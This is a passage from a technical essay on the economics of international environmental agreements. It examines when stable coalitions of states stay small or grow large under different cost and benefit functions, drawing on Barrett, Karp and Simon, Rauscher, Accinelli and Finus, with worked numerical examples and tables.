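The result fails without the premise about the first unit. In the earlier example with constant marginal cost, every unit cost 4.5 and five states formed a stable coalition. The formula still applies there. S(p) is zero up to a price of 4.5 and then jumps to 1, so g(5) is 0.5 and g(6) is −3.5. But this jump from zero means S is not concave, so neither proof applies.

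Marginal cost need not be constant for this to happen. Suppose every unit costs 5 more than in the standard case, so that C(q) = 5q + q²/2. Marginal cost still rises in a straight line, but no state contributes anything alone, and neither does any coalition of five or fewer. With a sixth member, all six contribute one unit each, and the new member gains 6 − 5.5 = 0.5 by joining. A seventh would lose 4 by joining, so the stable coalition has six members. With ten states, it secures 22 per cent of the gains from cooperation, compared with 12 per cent in the standard case.

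So convex marginal costs limit coalitions to three only for problems on which each state would do something alone.

### States of different sizes

Allowing for differences between states does not necessarily weaken the result. Schmidt, Drupp and colleagues (2022), in *Testing the free-rider hypothesis in climate policy*, kept linear benefits and quadratic costs but let populations differ. They found that at most two states join and that the largest is always one of them. If the largest has more than twice the population of the second largest, no other state joins it.

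The payoff functions imply that a state gains by joining only if its population is at least half the combined population of the existing members. With three equal states, the third just meets this condition. With populations of 10, 8 and 7 million, the smallest state would need at least 9 million, so it stays out. The coalition of three in the standard case therefore depends on exactly equal populations as well as on the tie-breaking convention.

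Other inequalities can have the opposite effect. Finus and McGinty (2019), in *The anti-paradox of cooperation*, let both benefits and costs differ between states and show that a coalition of all states can be stable, with very large gains, if the states that benefit most from contributions also tend to have the lowest costs. If members can pay one another, this result holds for many more distributions of benefits and costs. Pavlova and de Zeeuw also found large stable coalitions among unequal states, but only when the coalitions included states that find it expensive to cut emissions and suffer little from pollution. These members contribute little, so the larger coalition achieves hardly more than a small one. The assumption that states are identical therefore matters a good deal, and whether relaxing it helps depends on how benefits and costs vary together.

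### How well the theory fits behaviour

The two stability conditions and the shape of the cost curve together produce small coalitions. *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* attributes them entirely to the stability conditions, under which a state that leaves expects the others to carry on without it. But Karp and Simon keep both conditions and still obtain large coalitions with other cost functions.

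The evidence is mixed on whether people and governments behave as the model assumes. Karp and Simon cite three laboratory studies from 2009 that moderately support the prediction of low participation in the simplest game. Schmidt and colleagues tested a related prediction on actual climate policy. If each state considers only its own payoff, its carbon price should be proportional to its population, because a larger state suffers more of the damage its own emissions cause. They found no such relation across 195 countries. The United States has about 33 times as many people as Sweden, but in 2020 its average carbon price was $0.73 a tonne, against $67.40 in Sweden.

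Schmidt and colleagues conclude that other obstacles, such as lobbying and fears about competitiveness, may explain weak climate policies better than free-riding does. Carbon prices are only one measure of a state's effort, and the test concerns states acting alone rather than their decisions about treaties. The result still gives some reason to doubt that states compare payoffs in the way Proposition 1 requires, though it does not affect the proof.

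### How much three members secure

A coalition of three may achieve little or nearly all of the possible gains, depending on the number of states. Karp and Simon calculate its share when contributing q units costs a state q²/2M, so that a higher M lowers the cost. An outsider then contributes M units, and each coalition member contributes 3M.

The three members together add 6M units. These are worth 6M to each of the N states, or 6MN in all. Each member's cost rises by 4M, which makes 12M for the three, so the coalition produces a net gain of 6M(N − 2). If all N states acted jointly, the gain would be MN(N − 1)²/2. Dividing one by the other gives the formula for the share quoted earlier:

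12(N − 2) / (N(N − 1)²).

| States N | Share of the possible gains secured |
|---|---|
| 3 | 100% |
| 4 | 67% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 6 | 32% |
| 10 | 12% |
| 20 | 3% |
| 100 | 0.1% |

The share falls quickly because both the number of potential contributors and the amount each should contribute grow with N. With ten states, a coalition of three includes 30 per cent of them, but each member contributes only 3 units, while the joint optimum is 10 units per state.

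Small coalitions are therefore damaging only when many states matter. If four states could each contribute to a common good, three would secure two-thirds of what all four could achieve. With a hundred such states, a coalition of three would achieve almost nothing. Barrett made a similar point in his 1998 paper, using a linear, many-player prisoners' dilemma. In his model, only a "small" number of countries can sustain full cooperation, but the limit ranges from fewer than three to at least 200, depending on the problem.

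In the standard case with ten states, the third member is indifferent about joining. If it stayed out, the remaining pair would secure only 4 per cent of the possible gains. With a cost of q³/3, the third state does stay out, and the pair secures about 6 per cent. The exact percentage depends on the cost function, but it is low in each of these ten-state examples.

### Why cheaper contributions do not help

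The share of the possible gain that the agreement secures does not depend on M. If the cost of contributing fell to a tenth, every state, inside or outside the coalition, would contribute ten times as much. With ten states, the gain secured would rise from 48 to 480, but the possible gain would also rise, from 405 to 4,050. The world would be better off, but the share would still be 12 per cent.

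Membership would not change either. With linear benefits, this holds for any cost function, because multiplying S(p) by ten at every price also multiplies the joiner's gain by ten.

A cost reduction that changes the shape of the marginal cost curve can enlarge the stable coalition slightly. If a strictly convex curve became a straight line, the coalition would grow from two members to three. It could not grow further while marginal cost remained convex and states still contributed something on their own. A cheaper technology could sustain a fourth member only if it made marginal cost rise less steeply at higher contributions, as it does when the curve has a kink or a step.

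## Cost functions that allow large coalitions

Total costs can be convex even if the marginal cost curve flattens out at higher contributions. With such costs and linear benefits, Karp and Simon show that a coalition of any size can be stable, including one of all N states, and that it can secure all the possible gains even when these are large.

For a large coalition to form, the marginal cost curve has to flatten in the right place. In the standard case, a tenth member loses 32 through unilateral action and can recover this only if all members contribute more in response. For each unit that every member adds, the newcomer gets 10 units of benefit, one from each member, and incurs a cost of at least 9, because marginal cost has already reached that level. Its net gain is at most 1 per unit, so it will join only if its arrival leads every member to contribute at least 32 more units, whereas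 with quadratic costs each member adds only one.

### A kink in the marginal cost curve

Karp and Simon obtain a response of this size by putting a kink in the marginal cost curve. Suppose ten states face the standard cost function, and a new technology leaves the cost of the first 9 units unchanged but makes marginal cost rise more slowly after that. A coalition of nine still contributes 9 units per member. For a tenth state to join, the curve beyond 9 units must be at least (10 − 2)² = 64 times flatter. At that minimum, marginal cost reaches 10 at 73 units, so the tenth state's entry raises each member's contribution from 9 to 73.

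If the tenth state stays out, it benefits from 82 units and its own contribution costs 0.5, so its net payoff is 81.5. If it joins, total contributions are 730 and its own 73 units cost 648.5, so its net payoff is again 81.5. Because the payoffs are equal, it joins by the convention. With all ten states as members, the agreement achieves the full possible gain of 720.

The required flattening grows with the square of the coalition's size. The table applies Karp and Simon's formula to the standard case.

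| Members n | How many times flatter the curve must be | Contribution per member before the n-th state joins | Contribution per member afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| 5 | 9 | 4 | 13 |
| 10 | 64 | 9 | 73 |
| 20 | 324 | 19 | 343 |

The kink does not affect smaller contributions, so a coalition of three is also stable. A fourth state would lose 1.5 by joining, and a ninth would lose 24. The same ten states can therefore reach either a three-state agreement that secures 7 per cent of the possible gains or an agreement that secures all of them.

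### Coal, gas and solar

Karp and Simon adapt another example from work by Baker and Adu-Bonnah that shows how such a curve could arise. Each state generates its electricity from coal and emits one unit. It can switch entirely to gas, which cuts its emissions by x at a cost of a, or entirely to solar, which cuts them by the full unit at a cost of c. Every unit cut is worth 1 to every state.

With x = 0.5 and a = 0.6, gas costs 1.2 for each unit of emissions it avoids, and it takes a coalition of at least two states to switch to it. Switching from gas to solar avoids another half unit at an extra cost of c − 0.6. If c = 5.65, this extra cost is 10.1 per unit avoided, so a coalition of two to ten members chooses gas and a coalition of eleven chooses solar.

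Coalitions of two and eleven are stable. In a coalition of two, each member pays 0.6 for a total cut of 1 and would get nothing if the other left. A third state would add half a unit at a cost of 0.6, losing 0.1, so it stays out. The fourth to tenth states would each lose 0.1 too. Outside a coalition of ten, an eleventh state gets a benefit of 5 from the members' gas plants for free. If it joins, the whole group switches to solar, and it gets a benefit of 11 and pays 5.65. This leaves it with 5.35, which is 0.35 more than it gets by staying out. A twelfth state would gain only one more unit of benefit at a cost of 5.65, so it stays out.

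A slightly higher cost of solar makes the large coalition unstable. If c = 6.05, it still takes eleven members to make solar worthwhile, but the eleventh would net 4.95 by joining and 5 by staying out, so only the coalition of two is stable.

The illustration below assumes twenty states and compares these outcomes with those before gas became competitive. In that earlier period, the example reduces to the previous one with constant marginal cost.

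| Cost of solar c | Stable members without gas | Share of gains secured | Stable members with gas | Share of gains secured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.65 | 6 | 30% | 2 or 11 | 7% or 55% |
| 6.05 | 7 | 35% | 2 | 7% |

An innovation that makes gas competitive can therefore nearly double what the agreement achieves or cut it by more than three-quarters. When c = 5.65, either can happen, depending on which of the two stable coalitions forms.

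### Why a cheap first step helps

Most values of c support a large coalition, including 5.65 but not 6.05. Eleven members are needed for solar when c is above 5.6 and at most 6.1. In that range, the eleventh state gets 11 − c by joining and 5 by staying out, so it joins if c is at most 6, which covers four-fifths of the range. The pattern repeats with twelve members for c up to 6.6, thirteen up to 7.1, and so on.

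In general, Karp and Simon's stability condition implies that the large coalition survives for a fraction

(1 − a)/(1 − x)

of the values of c, provided that c is high enough for solar to need a much larger coalition than gas. With x = 0.5, the fraction is 80 per cent when gas costs 0.6, 50 per cent when it costs 0.75 and 20 per cent when it costs 0.9. If gas costs 1 or more, no solar coalition is stable.

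Cheaper gas makes a solar agreement easier to sustain, even though gas is the alternative to solar. A state that joins a coalition of gas users has to adopt gas too before the group moves on to solar. Adopting gas costs the newcomer a, and its own cut brings it a benefit of only x, so it loses a − x. When gas is cheaper, this loss is smaller, and the newcomer has less to recover from the switch to solar.

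Cheaper gas can also rescue the coalition in the second row of the table. Suppose c stays at 6.05 and the cost of gas falls from 0.6 to 0.52. The extra cost of going from gas to solar rises to 11.06 per unit, so eleven members would now choose gas and twelve would choose solar. The twelfth state gets a free benefit of 5.5 if it stays out and 12 − 6.05 = 5.95 if it joins, so it joins.

If gas cost less than 0.5, each state would gain by switching on its own, so all would switch without an agreement. The newcomer would then lose nothing in the first step. With a = 0.45 and c = 5.65, for example, the eleventh state gains 0.3 by joining, and eleven is the only stable size, assuming indifferent states join. Unlike in the example with constant marginal cost, the large coalition here does not depend on states refusing to act alone.

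However, a small change in c can make a coalition either more or less stable. Karp and Simon prove that a lower a never destroys a stable solar coalition, but find no such rule for x or c, because a coalition must have a whole number of members. A small rise in c reduces the eleventh state's gain until it becomes a loss, and a further rise brings in a twelfth member and restores the gain.

### The smallest cost reduction that is enough

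Karp and Simon's Proposition 2 gives the smallest cost reduction that makes a coalition of at least n states stable. They measure a reduction by the area between the old and new marginal cost curves, and consider only reductions that do not raise marginal cost anywhere. The smallest sufficient reduction equals what the n-th state would have lost by joining under the old costs.

In the standard case, a tenth member would lose 31.5 by joining, so its cost must fall by 31.5. The simplest way to do this is to lower the cost of units that members already contribute, while leaving marginal cost unchanged at the level that a coalition of nine chooses. If marginal cost fell at that level too, the nine would contribute more without the tenth, which would make staying out more attractive. Each member of a coalition of ten still contributes 10 units, but at a cost of 18.5 instead of 50.

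| Members n | Smallest sufficient reduction | Original cost of a member's n units | Reduction as a share of that cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.5 | 8 | 19% |
| 5 | 4 | 12.5 | 32% |
| 10 | 31.5 | 50 | 63% |
| 20 | 161.5 | 200 | 81% |
| 100 | 4,801.5 | 5,000 | 96% |

Adding a fourth member therefore requires only a modest cost reduction in the right place. For larger coalitions, the reduction has to remove most of the cost, which makes it harder to claim that the agreement secures large gains. In Karp and Simon's construction for ten members, marginal cost stays at 1 from the first unit to almost the ninth. Each of these units is worth exactly 1 to the state that contributes it, so a state acting alone is indifferent to supplying them. Karp and Simon assume that outsiders choose the lowest of their equally good options, which is one unit. On that assumption, the gains from cooperation among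 ten states are 720. If states instead chose the highest, each would contribute 8.875 units without any agreement, and the gains would be about 11.

Other reductions of the same size narrowly avoid the tie. With ten members, they can leave the marginal cost of these units at no more than about 1.13. The agreement is then valuable, but if costs fell slightly further, states would do most of what it requires without it, and it would hardly matter.

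Karp and Simon note that their measure excludes innovations that raise marginal cost at some levels while lowering it at others, as the arrival of gas does in their example. With such an innovation, a much smaller cost reduction might support the same membership. They also show that a suitable cost reduction can make a large coalition stable when benefits level off, although they do not calculate the smallest reduction needed.

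### Smooth curves have to be almost straight

A kink or a step is a special shape, and it would be useful to know whether a smooth curve that bends gently could do the same. The following illustration uses the cost function q^(1 + 1/θ). When θ = 1 this is quadratic apart from a constant, and a higher θ makes marginal cost flatten more strongly. The function S(p), the contribution at which marginal cost equals p, is then proportional to p^θ. Putting this into the formula for the joiner's gain shows that an n-th state joins if

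(n^(θ+1) − 1)/(θ + 1) ≥ (n − 1)^(θ+1).

The stable coalition stays at three members until θ reaches about 5.5, so a fourth is certain to join at θ = 6. A tenth joins only when θ exceeds 32.

| Coalition size | Exponent of the cost function must be below | Increase in each member's contribution when the last state joins |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.18 | 5-fold |
| 5 | 1.10 | 8-fold |
| 10 | 1.03 | 30-fold |
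| 20 | 1.01 | 83-fold |

With an exponent of exactly 1, every unit would cost the same. With an exponent of 1.5, the marginal cost curve flattens along its whole length, but the stable coalition has three members, as in the standard case. When states would contribute something alone, a larger coalition therefore requires breaking the third property of the quadratic function, but mild flattening is not enough.

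Karp and Sakamoto (2018), in *Sober optimism and the formation of international environmental agreements*, describe the same pattern for power functions. The stable coalition has two members for exponents above 2 and three at exactly 2, and its size approaches the total number of states as the exponent falls towards 1. The benefit of cooperation does not steadily rise or fall as the exponent changes, so they consider it generally unwarranted to claim that states cooperate least when cooperation is most valuable.

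### Large coalitions that achieve little

The main published objection rests on the last column of the table. Rauscher (2019), in *Stable International Environmental Agreements*, accepts that large coalitions can be stable but argues that they achieve almost nothing unless they include every state. Under his cost function, a state acting alone contributes nothing, and the total cost of contributing includes a power term like the one above. Exponents of 1.2, 1.1 and 1.01 give stable coalitions of 4, 5 and 23 members.

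When the 23rd country joins, each member's contribution rises by a factor of about 105 according to his formula, though his table gives 130. Contributions keep multiplying as membership grows beyond the stable size, so members of a partial coalition contribute a tiny fraction of what full cooperation would require. With 100 countries and an exponent of 1.1, each of the five members contributes roughly one 80-trillionth of the amount that would be best for the world. With 23 members, that fraction has 65 zeros after the decimal point.

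The kinked curve has the same weakness in a milder form. Suppose there are a hundred states instead of ten, and marginal cost continues along its flatter slope. Ten members still contribute 73 units each, but full cooperation would now require 5,833 units from every state. The coalition secures about 0.25 per cent of the possible gains, not much better than the 0.1 per cent that three members secure in the standard case.

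Rauscher sees one way to avoid the paradox, an S-shaped marginal cost curve that flattens until the coalition reaches its stable size and then steepens. He considers it unlikely that the curve would steepen at exactly that point. If it did so earlier, the coalition would be small, and if later, the coalition would be large but achieve little. In the published reviews of *Stable International Environmental Agreements*, a referee asked when such a change of curvature would be reasonable and suggested adding a real-life example. Rauscher replied that the change would reflect the properties of the technology, and that an example would be welcome but the paper was conceptual.

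Karp and Simon's solar example meets Rauscher's condition without relying on coincidence. A state that has switched entirely to solar has no emissions left to cut, so its marginal cost curve becomes vertical there. The coalition forms at the size where solar first becomes worthwhile, and its members then switch completely. Each contributes as much as it would under full cooperation, so eleven members out of twenty secure 55 per cent of the possible gains, and eleven out of a hundred would secure 11 per cent. Rauscher's objection is therefore strong against smooth curves and against kinks with nothing beyond them, but weak against a large final step that completes the task.

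### How much depends on exact numbers

Karp and Simon say that the stability of the solar coalition depends "in a fragile way on parameter values". The result from the kink is even more fragile. In the example with ten states, the kink comes at a marginal cost of 9. If it came at 8.9, with the same flattening by a factor of 64, a coalition of nine would already be on the flatter part of the curve and would contribute 15.3 units per member instead of 9. The tenth state would get more benefit without joining, and would lose about 50 by joining. The ninth would not join either, so only the coalition of three would remain stable.

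The length of the flat part also matters. If no state could contribute more than 40 units, a tenth member's joining could raise each member's contribution from 9 to 40 but not to 73, and the tenth member would lose 8.5 by joining.

The solar example tolerates more variation because members of smaller coalitions stay at the gas level. Ten members contribute half a unit each whether solar needs 10.1 members or 10.9, so a small change in cost does not give outsiders a much larger free benefit. Such a change can still remove the coalition, as the case of c = 6.05 shows, but only within a narrow range of costs when the first step has a low cost.

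The two stability conditions also do not determine which coalition forms in either example. With the kinked curve, all ten states would be better off with full membership, where each gets 81.5, than with a coalition of three, where members get 11.5 and outsiders 15.5. But an outsider expects to lose by joining the three alone, so reaching the larger coalition requires several states to join together, each confident that enough others will. This is easier than the problem in the standard case, where a coalition of ten would fall apart even if all the states had joined.

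Karp and Simon chose the kink in their cost functions to fit the conclusion, calculating its position and slope from the coalition size they want. They argue in defence that unusual curves arise naturally when a state can choose between several technologies. The state uses the cheapest first, so its marginal cost curve rises in steps, and a stepped curve cannot be convex throughout because it goes flat again after each rise.

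The defence shows that convex marginal cost is a poor default assumption, but not that large coalitions are common. A staircase with many small steps is close to a smooth curve, so coalitions will be about as large as that curve allows. Large coalitions need a long, expensive step after earlier steps that nearly pay for themselves. Rauscher cites a McKinsey estimate of global abatement costs in which some options save money, the curve is then nearly linear with some kinks, and it becomes convex for ambitious targets. That curve has the cheap early steps but lacks the long, expensive one after them.

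Karp and Simon claim no more than this evidence supports. In their conclusion, they warn that the results alone do not justify optimism about actual global agreements, because the required cost functions "might be difficult to design in practice". They mainly object to drawing sweeping conclusions from particular examples, an objection that also applies to their own.

### How later papers received the result

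Karp and Simon's paper had 57 citations by April 2025, according to EconPapers, an index of economics research, but it did not change the field's main conclusion. Karp and Sakamoto wrote in 2018 that the pessimistic conclusions "continue to hold sway in the profession", even though relaxing the assumptions about functional forms might reverse them. Their example was the economist William Nordhaus, who used one of the simplest models to conclude in 2015 that climate cooperation might need trade sanctions.

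Judging by their titles, many later papers that cite Karp and Simon look for larger coalitions by changing the rules of the game, adding tariffs, border charges on carbon, renegotiation or altruistic preferences. Few titles mention the shape of the cost curve. Karp and Sakamoto likewise changed the rules, letting states reopen negotiations while keeping a standard technology. Schmidt and colleagues extended the model to states of different sizes, starting from the benchmark of three identical members.

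Others have continued to defend the paradox. Finus and colleagues' 2021 working paper lists Karp and Simon in its references, but the results it generalises come from quadratic models. *International Environmental Agreements with Emission Abatement and Adaptation choices* (2022) reports that the paradox holds for general functional forms when members move first. As in Diamantoudi and colleagues' account of the inverse link, large coalitions form only when abatement is cheap, and they then add little.

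That last result is hard to extend to every convex cost function. Karp and Simon state that any cost reduction that makes a coalition of at least n states stable under simultaneous moves also does so when members move first. The two papers do not directly contradict each other, because countries choose different things in each, with the later paper separating emissions from abatement. But "general" functions in this literature may exclude the steps and kinks that Karp and Simon's large coalitions depend on.

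## Benefits that level off

With linear benefits, an outsider contributes the same amount whatever the members do. But many public goods have concave benefits, meaning that each further unit is worth less than the last. The first cuts in a pollutant, for example, may prevent serious damage, while later cuts prevent only a nuisance. With concave benefits, outsiders have a reason to do less when members do more, whereas benefits that jump at a threshold create different incentives.

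### Why outsiders cut back

When members raise the total, the value of one more unit falls below the cost of the outsider's last unit. The outsider therefore reduces its contribution until the two are equal again, which offsets part of the members' increase.

The earlier ten-state example with quadratic benefits and costs, at c = 1, illustrates the damage. Each state acting alone contributes 5 units and gets a payoff of 362.5. If two states formed a coalition and the other eight stayed at 5 units, each member would contribute 8.6 units and get 371.4, so the coalition would be worth forming. But the outsiders respond by cutting their contributions to 4.5 units each. The pair then contributes 8.2 more units in total than it did without an agreement, the outsiders contribute 3.6 fewer in total, and each member's payoff falls to 355.4.

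This is why no coalition formed in that row of the earlier table when all states moved at the same time. Finus and colleagues prove in their article on adaptation that, with quadratic functions and simultaneous moves, a stable coalition never has more than two members if outsiders respond in this way, whereas linear benefits allowed three. In their simulations with 100 states, when contributions are cheap, each enlargement leaves the existing members and the newcomer jointly worse off until the coalition has about 17 members.

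### A large coalition with concave benefits

Large coalitions can still be stable when benefits level off, if the cost function has the right shape. Proposition 4 of Karp and Simon applies to any smooth, strictly concave benefit function and any smooth, strictly convex cost function, provided that every state contributes something. For any number n up to the total number of states, some reduction in costs makes a coalition of at least n members stable. This reduction never raises marginal cost, and total cost remains convex.

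Their construction has to stop outsiders from cutting back when the n-th state joins. It does so with a new marginal cost curve in three parts:

- The curve first runs almost flat, at a level low enough for outsiders to contribute nearly as much as the members of a coalition of n − 1 would.
- Just short of that contribution, it turns almost vertical. Outsiders stop on this steep part, where a fall in the value of one more unit hardly changes what they contribute.
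- Beyond it, the curve follows the original one.

An outsider that joins now barely has to raise its own contribution, because it already contributes nearly as much as the members, so only the collective response remains. Suppose this response raises each member's contribution by a small amount d. The newcomer benefits from n × d extra units. The last of these is worth as much to the whole coalition as it costs the member that supplies it, and earlier units are worth more and cost less. The newcomer therefore gains by joining.

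The construction is very special because the steep part has to come at a contribution that depends on the benefit function, the number of states and the chosen n. It also leads states to make most of their contributions without an agreement. In the ten-state example, a curve built to support all ten members would lead each state to contribute almost 9 units on its own, up from 5. The agreement would raise this to 9.1, and the gains from cooperation would fall from 920 to about 0.5. Karp and Simon's proposition therefore secures the membership, but with these functions the result looks much like the inverse link.

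Large gains are possible if benefits level off slowly enough. Suppose states have the kinked cost curve from the example with linear benefits, and marginal cost becomes 100 times flatter after 9 units. The value of one more unit starts at 1 and falls by 0.01 for every 1,000 units in the total. In this illustration, all ten states join, each contributes about 99 units, and total welfare rises from 95 to 941. The linear result still holds because the benefits are nearly linear.

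### Coalitions that grow with the gains

Concave benefits can also produce large coalitions without any unusual feature in the cost curve. Accinelli, Afsar and colleagues (2025), in *Barrett's paradox of cooperation in the case of quasi-linear utilities*, extend a model by Baliga and Maskin (2003), in *Mechanism design for the environment*. Accinelli and colleagues give each state j the payoff

r^α − r_j,

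where r is the total contribution and r_j is the state's own. Every unit costs its contributor 1. The exponent α lies between 0 and 1 and is the elasticity of the benefit, so a 1 per cent rise in the total raises each state's benefit by about α per cent. The closer α is to 1, the more slowly benefits level off.

Accinelli and colleagues prove that, as α rises, the stable coalition grows from one member to all N. The ratio of welfare under full cooperation to welfare with no agreement (the "gap of cooperation") also grows without limit. Membership and the possible gains therefore increase together, whereas in the small-coalition paradox membership falls as the possible gains rise.

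The stability condition takes three steps to derive. A coalition of n states values one more unit at nαr^(α−1), which equals the cost of 1 when

r = (nα)^(1/(1−α)).

The members already supply more than the total an outsider would want, α^(1/(1−α)), so outsiders contribute nothing. They therefore have nothing left to cut as the coalition grows, and the cutbacks that made the pair fail in the quadratic example cannot happen here.

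At the coalition's chosen total, each member's share of the cost, r/n, equals αr^α, which is a fraction α of its benefit. A member therefore keeps the fraction 1 − α, while an outsider keeps its whole benefit.

The n-th state joins if what it keeps as a member is at least the whole benefit it would get outside a coalition of n − 1. Its arrival multiplies the benefit by (n/(n − 1))^(α/(1−α)), so the condition is

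(n/(n − 1))^(α/(1−α)) ≥ 1/(1 − α).

For a coalition of two, this assumes that a state leaving the pair lets others supply the small remaining total. The left side falls as n rises, so the stable coalition is the largest one that meets the condition, or all N states if N is smaller.

At α = 0.95, for example, a member keeps a twentieth of its benefit, so joining is worthwhile only if it multiplies that benefit by at least 20. A sixth member joins because doing so multiplies its benefit by 32, but a seventh stays out because the multiple would be less than 19. The same calculation gives two members at α = 0.5, where the second is indifferent to joining, four at 0.9 and 22 at 0.99.

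Baliga and Maskin argue that free-riding pays because a community that stays out saves its entire cost, while the others reduce pollution only a little less. They conclude that an efficient outcome requires compulsory participation. Their argument holds with ten states and α = 0.5, where a member that leaves loses 10 per cent of its benefit and saves a cost equal to 50 per cent of its original benefit. At α = 0.98, however, it would lose more than 99 per cent of its benefit to save a cost equal to 98 per cent, so all ten members stay.

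### Coalition size and welfare achieved

The larger coalitions achieve less than their membership suggests. For a coalition of n out of N states, welfare as a share of what full cooperation would produce is

(n/N)^(1/(1−α)) × (N/n − α)/(1 − α).

The table applies this formula to an example with ten states. The two middle columns show total welfare as a multiple of its level with no agreement.

| α | Stable members | Full cooperation | Stable coalition | Share of full-cooperation welfare |
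|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 5.3 | 1.9 | 36% |
| 0.8 | 3 | 2,200 | 67 | 3% |
| 0.9 | 4 | 110 million | 180,000 | 0.2% |
| 0.95 | 6 | 5.5 × 10¹⁷ | 2.9 × 10¹⁴ | 0.05% |
| 0.97 | 9 | 7 × 10³⁰ | 10³⁰ | 14% |
| 0.98 | 10 | 2 × 10⁴⁷ | 2 × 10⁴⁷ | 100% |

At α = 0.95, six of the ten states join. Welfare under their agreement is only about 0.05 per cent of what full cooperation would achieve, but almost 300 trillion times the welfare with no agreement. Whether the coalition counts as a success therefore depends on which of the two it is compared with.

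Accinelli and colleagues show that the share falls until the stable coalition has roughly N/e members, a little over a third of all states, and then rises. With ten states, the low point would be near four members. Because membership increases in whole numbers, the share is actually lowest, at about 0.02 per cent, with five members, just before the sixth joins.

Accinelli and colleagues read these results as a new form of Barrett's paradox. Large coalitions had little to gain in Barrett's quadratic model, but here they have an enormous amount to gain and may still leave most of it unrealised, even when only one state stays out. A coalition of nine states out of ten realises 14 per cent of the potential gain. They consider the paradox resolved only when α is high enough for every state to join.

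They also point out that members fare much worse than outsiders, which makes it hard to persuade states to form the coalition. In the derivation above, an outsider's payoff is 1/(1 − α) times a member's, so it is twice as large at α = 0.5 and twenty times as large at α = 0.95.

The enormous figures are also a reason for caution about the function. At α = 0.95, ten states acting alone would supply about a third of a unit in total, while a coalition of two would supply 376,000 units. Large coalitions form because each new member raises effort enormously, as happened with the nearly linear cost functions that Rauscher criticised. His objection that a partial coalition achieves almost nothing applies equally here.

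Real states would face some limit on what they can contribute. Suppose the limit is 100 units for each of the ten. In a coalition of two, each member would already contribute the maximum. A third member would add 100 units at a cost of 100 but gain only 72 from them. The stable coalition therefore shrinks from six members to two. Yet those two achieve 22 per cent of full-cooperation welfare, compared with 0.05 per cent for the six without a limit, because the limit also greatly reduces what full cooperation can achieve.

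### States that value the good differently

In a follow-up, *Stable coalition formation through bargaining for the preservation of public goods* (2025), Accinelli and colleagues let each state value the good differently. States join or leave coalitions according to their incentives, and a coalition is stable when this process ends there. One such coalition consists of the states that value the good most. It again grows from a single member to all states as the elasticity rises, but differences between states tend to make it smaller.

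Accinelli and colleagues find that the paradox persists even for large coalitions if the outsiders value the good a fair amount. It disappears if they value it very little, or if the elasticity is high enough for everyone to join.

The reason becomes clear when each state's valuation multiplies its benefit. The formula for the welfare share then applies to unequal states, with the members' share of the total valuation in place of n/N. At α = 0.95, members who hold 60 per cent of the total valuation secure 0.05 per cent of full-cooperation welfare. If they hold 90 per cent, they secure 39 per cent, and if they hold 98 per cent, they secure 94 per cent. The number of members and how they divide the cost do not affect these figures, but they do affect whether the coalition is stable. The number of members is therefore a poor guide to what an agreement achieves when a few states care far more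 than the rest.

In the follow-up by Accinelli and colleagues, states differ in how much they value the good. The finding that these differences reduce membership need not conflict with Finus and McGinty's more favourable result, which depends on costs differing along with benefits.

### When outsiders contribute more

In all these cases, outsiders either cut back or contribute nothing. The adaptation model of Finus and colleagues allows the opposite response. Each country chooses how much to cut its emissions and how much to spend on adaptation, which protects only itself. Its payoff is

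B(M, a) − C(m) − D(a),

where M is the total cut in emissions, m is the country's own cut, a is its adaptation, and C and D are the costs of the two.

Suppose other countries cut their emissions further. The direct effect is that another cut is worth less to a country, because benefits level off. But the country also needs less protection, so it spends less on adaptation, which leaves it with more to gain from a further cut in emissions. If this indirect effect is stronger, the country responds to the others' cuts by cutting more itself.

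Finus and colleagues combine the two effects in a single expression:

Ψ = B_MM + (B_Ma)²/(D_aa − B_aa).

The subscripts denote second derivatives. The first term is negative and measures how quickly the benefits of emission cuts level off. The second is positive and measures the indirect effect, which is strong when adaptation greatly changes the value of emission cuts and when countries can easily adjust their adaptation. Outsiders contribute less if Ψ is negative and more if it is positive.

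The formula squares B_Ma, so the indirect effect is positive whether adaptation lowers or raises the value of emission cuts. If adaptation and emission cuts are complements, other countries' cuts lead a country to adapt more, which makes its own cuts more valuable.

With quadratic functions and at least seven countries, a coalition of three is always stable when Ψ is positive. If Ψ is large enough, a coalition of all countries is stable too, and every country prefers it to the coalition of three. No other size is stable. The full coalition is stable because if one member left, the rest would cut much less, at a point where the lost cuts are especially valuable.

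The conditions for this are narrow. The model has a single well-behaved solution only if Ψ does not exceed a limit, which is 5 in one set of simulations with 100 countries. At 4.49 the stable coalition still had three members, and the full coalition appeared only at about 4.99. The full coalition needs a still higher Ψ when members move first. For a coalition of a given size, members' leadership makes everyone better off, but it now benefits outsiders more than members. Outsiders do more in response, but members' costs rise more than outsiders' costs do.

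Finus and colleagues then compare the welfare gains from full cooperation and from the stable coalition, both measured against no agreement. In their base case, where emission cuts and adaptation are substitutes, full cooperation could raise welfare by 176 per cent, but the stable coalition of three raises it by only 0.2 per cent. In cases where the stable coalition includes all 100 countries, the possible gain is at most about 0.01 per cent, probably partly because countries that can so easily substitute adaptation for emission cuts can protect themselves without an agreement.

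If the two are complements, the same coalition of 100 countries secures gains of more than a million per cent. Finus and colleagues consider this exception to the paradox unrealistic. They found one claimed example of complements in the literature, flood prevention along the Brahmaputra and Ganges rivers. They also cite studies in which stricter environmental standards in one country accompany stricter standards in others, because of political pressure, the spread of cheaper technology, and trade. Those channels don't involve adaptation, so outsiders may respond positively for reasons the model leaves out, and its narrow conditions for a full coalition need not apply in those cases.

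## Thresholds, fixed costs and increasing returns

One state's departure usually does the others little harm when payoffs change smoothly, but it can do every state great harm when payoffs jump. The problem may then become a coordination game, in which each state wants to contribute if enough others do. This game also has a worse equilibrium, in which no state does more than it would alone. A treaty therefore has to move states to the better equilibrium, but once they are there, none gains by leaving.

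The example throughout this section is a group of five states, each with the standard payoff, Q − q²/2. Each state contributes 1 unit and gets 4.5 when all act alone, but would contribute 5 units and get 12.5 if all acted jointly. Without any jump in payoffs, the stable coalition has three states.

### A known threshold

Barrett (2013), in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, adds a catastrophe to this model. Every state loses X unless total contributions reach a threshold T:

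- payoff if Q ≥ T: Q − q²/2
- payoff if Q < T: Q − q²/2 − X

He has climate change in mind but suggests that the model could, with some changes, also describe space debris, antibiotic resistance or the collapse of a fish stock.

Suppose T = 30. If the five states share the task equally, each contributes 6 units and gets 30 − 18 = 12. If they ignore the catastrophe and contribute 5 units each, each gets 12.5 − X. Avoiding the catastrophe is therefore worthwhile for the group if X is at least 0.5.

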